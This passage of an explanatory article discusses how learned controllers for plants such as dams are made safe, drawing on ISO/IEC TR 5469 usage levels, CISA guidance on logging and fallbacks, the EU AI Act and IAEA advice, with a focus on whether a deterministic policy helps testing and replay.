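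The proof assumes exact gradients, but training usually estimates them from samples. The method also does not check the controller's actions after training. A check that runs while the controller is in service can guard against bad actions the controller proposes, whether they come from a random draw, a training error or a faulty software update, but the check can itself fail, for example because of a wrong sensor reading.

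The two kinds of protection also rest on different evidence. Benchmark studies can measure the worst of thousands of episodes, but only in simulation. Live plants include real pumps, sensors and people, but operators can't let them fail repeatedly to measure the tail. An engineer therefore needs simulated tests to find out how often the controller would reach its limits, and tests on the actual plant to confirm that the limits work.

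### An independent protection system

Functional safety engineering deals with systems that detect danger and bring equipment to a safe state. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the text of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which offers guidance on using AI in and alongside safety systems. ISO and IEC note that mature functional-safety standards do not yet cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it.

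Their example scheme classifies AI by its role in the plant. The right-hand column applies it to a dam.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example at a dam |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make automated decisions | A learned rule that closes the gates in an emergency |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, unable to make automated decisions | Learned diagnosis of faulty level sensors |
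| B1 and B2 | A tool for developing the safety system | Software that helps to design the emergency rule |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned release controller behind an independent gate limit |
| D | Separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function | A learned price forecast on an isolated computer |

An independent gate limit can therefore move the learned controller from level A1 to level C, but not usually to level D, because the controller still affects how often the limit has to act. Suppose the limit fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. The combined failure rate is about once in 1,000 years if the controller proposes a dangerous release once a year, but about once in 19 years if it proposes one every week. Good training still matters even with a protection system, and an operator should treat a rise in interventions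 as a warning.

ISO and IEC also classify the technology itself. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards, and Class II can meet the necessary requirements with additional methods. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. ISO and IEC expect deep-learning models to fall mostly into Class II or III. The scheme has no accepted route for Class III technology at levels A to C, so an independent gate limit doesn't by itself make every neural network acceptable.

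For levels A to C, the scheme also restricts learning to development. A controller that kept learning in service would gradually become different from the one the engineers had tested.

### Repeatable tests

Someone who approves a controller needs to know that the test results will still apply when it is in service, which is easier if the controller is deterministic. If an engineer tests a dam controller on 1,000 recorded storms in a simulator with no random events of its own, a deterministic policy needs only one run per storm, because a second run would give the same result. A random policy could pass every storm in the first round and fail one in the second.

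Repeatability also helps after retraining. ISO and IEC warn that training data added to reduce one hazard can affect how the model handles others, so engineers can't test each correction separately. If the policy is deterministic, they can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and list every input for which the action changed. For a random policy, they have to compare the two probability distributions or use the same random seed for both versions.

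Deterministic policies also make some proofs simpler. If both the policy and the plant are deterministic, Hao and colleagues' measure of future risk is zero exactly when the policy will keep the plant within its limits for ever. Their software uses a smooth approximation that can give even safe states a small positive value, so an engineer has to choose a threshold instead of checking for zero.

Passing a test on one input is little evidence about untested inputs. ISO and IEC observe that AI outputs can seem random even when the algorithm is deterministic, because the range of possible situations is so large. The band rule, for example, gives the same answer every time at an inflow of 79 million cubic metres, but testing it there would not show that it opens the gates fully at 80.5 million. The engineer still needs to test at and between the limits, and using a deterministic policy doesn't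 by itself reduce the number of clean runs needed to bound the probability of a rare failure.

### A traceable cause for each action

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the fullest guidance on records. It is voluntary guidance issued jointly by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other security agencies, from seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

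CISA and its partners advise operators to log the AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to record its actions under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. An investigator can then tell whether the learned controller, a conventional rule or a member of staff took a particular action, such as opening a gate.

An investigator who has a copy of a deterministic policy's weights can replay the recorded inputs and change them one at a time. If the gates stay shut when the inflow reading is lowered by 2 units, that reading contributed to the decision to open them. A random policy allows the same test if the operator saved the random seed. Without the seed, the investigator can't tell whether the changed input or a different random draw changed the action. Rounding differences can affect the replay for both kinds of policy.

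A replay can show which input triggered an action, but not why the policy responds to it that way. CISA and its partners suggest that operators explore models and tools that make decisions easier to understand, but they consider it an open question whether such tools are good enough for industrial plants.

### Bounds and fallbacks

CISA and its partners advise operators to set safe operating bounds and to decide in advance when the plant should return to a conventional system, such as when the AI system's performance or safety falls below a set threshold. They also advise operators to limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop and to ensure that any process that uses AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control.

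Human supervision may be too slow. If a controller acts every five minutes and an operator needs 15 minutes to notice a fault and take over, the controller can act three times before the operator steps in. The operator can probably still correct the result in a cooling plant, but not at a dam whose gates have opened fully. CISA and its partners warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators know about them. A dam therefore needs an automatic limit on how much water it releases, with human control as a further safeguard.

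A human who overrides a controller can also make matters worse. ISO and IEC give the example of a driver who doesn't know that the road is icy, can't see why the automated car is going so carefully, and takes over. Similarly, a plant operator might override a low release because the screen doesn't show that a downstream gauge is rising. Operators need to know why the controller acted, which is another reason to make its actions traceable to a cause.

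Fallbacks also need maintenance. CISA and its partners point out that staff who rarely run a plant by hand lose the skill. They recommend training staff to check the AI system's output against other sensors and to know what to do when it is wrong. They also advise operators to test new systems away from the live plant first, then on realistic equipment, and finally in production. These tests should include the switch to the fallback, since a backup rule that has never taken over may fail when needed.

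### Whether the rules require determinism

CISA and its partners do not ask for a deterministic controller. They mention built-in randomness when describing large language models, whose developers usually include it so that the same input doesn't always produce the same response. They advise that such models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, because the models may be unreliable and can invent plausible false information. Setting a language model to always choose its most probable output would not resolve those concerns.

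ISO and IEC come closer to requiring determinism. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of their text describes the behaviour that engineers test as "ideally deterministic and repeatable". The word "ideally" makes this a preference, and the passage concerns models that keep changing after testing, not models that choose actions at random. ISO and IEC address random actions in their discussion of exploration, where they warn that it is dangerous for a system to explore at random while connected to a hazardous process, and propose disconnecting the two. Google's cooling experiment instead limited exploration to settings known to be safe.

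The EU AI Act, which is binding law, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of certain critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers of such systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. The system must also be suitably accurate and robust, and consistently so. Under the Act, providers can use backup and fail-safe plans to make a system robust.

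None of these duties mentions deterministic policies. A random policy could satisfy the duty of consistency if its accuracy and failure rate stayed stable, though its provider would have to do more work to show this. The duties also may not apply to every learned controller. A recital to the Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI system that shuts the gates in an emergency fits this description better than one that sets the daily release.

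The duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), the International Atomic Energy Agency explicitly recommends deterministic behaviour for digital safety systems, such as the one that shuts down a reactor. This means that the same sequence of inputs within the specification always produces the same outputs. The agency also recommends deterministic timing, with a guaranteed maximum delay. For a dam, the closest equivalent to such a safety system is the independent gate limit, which can be a simple fixed rule even if the controller behind it is a neural network that chooses its releases at random.
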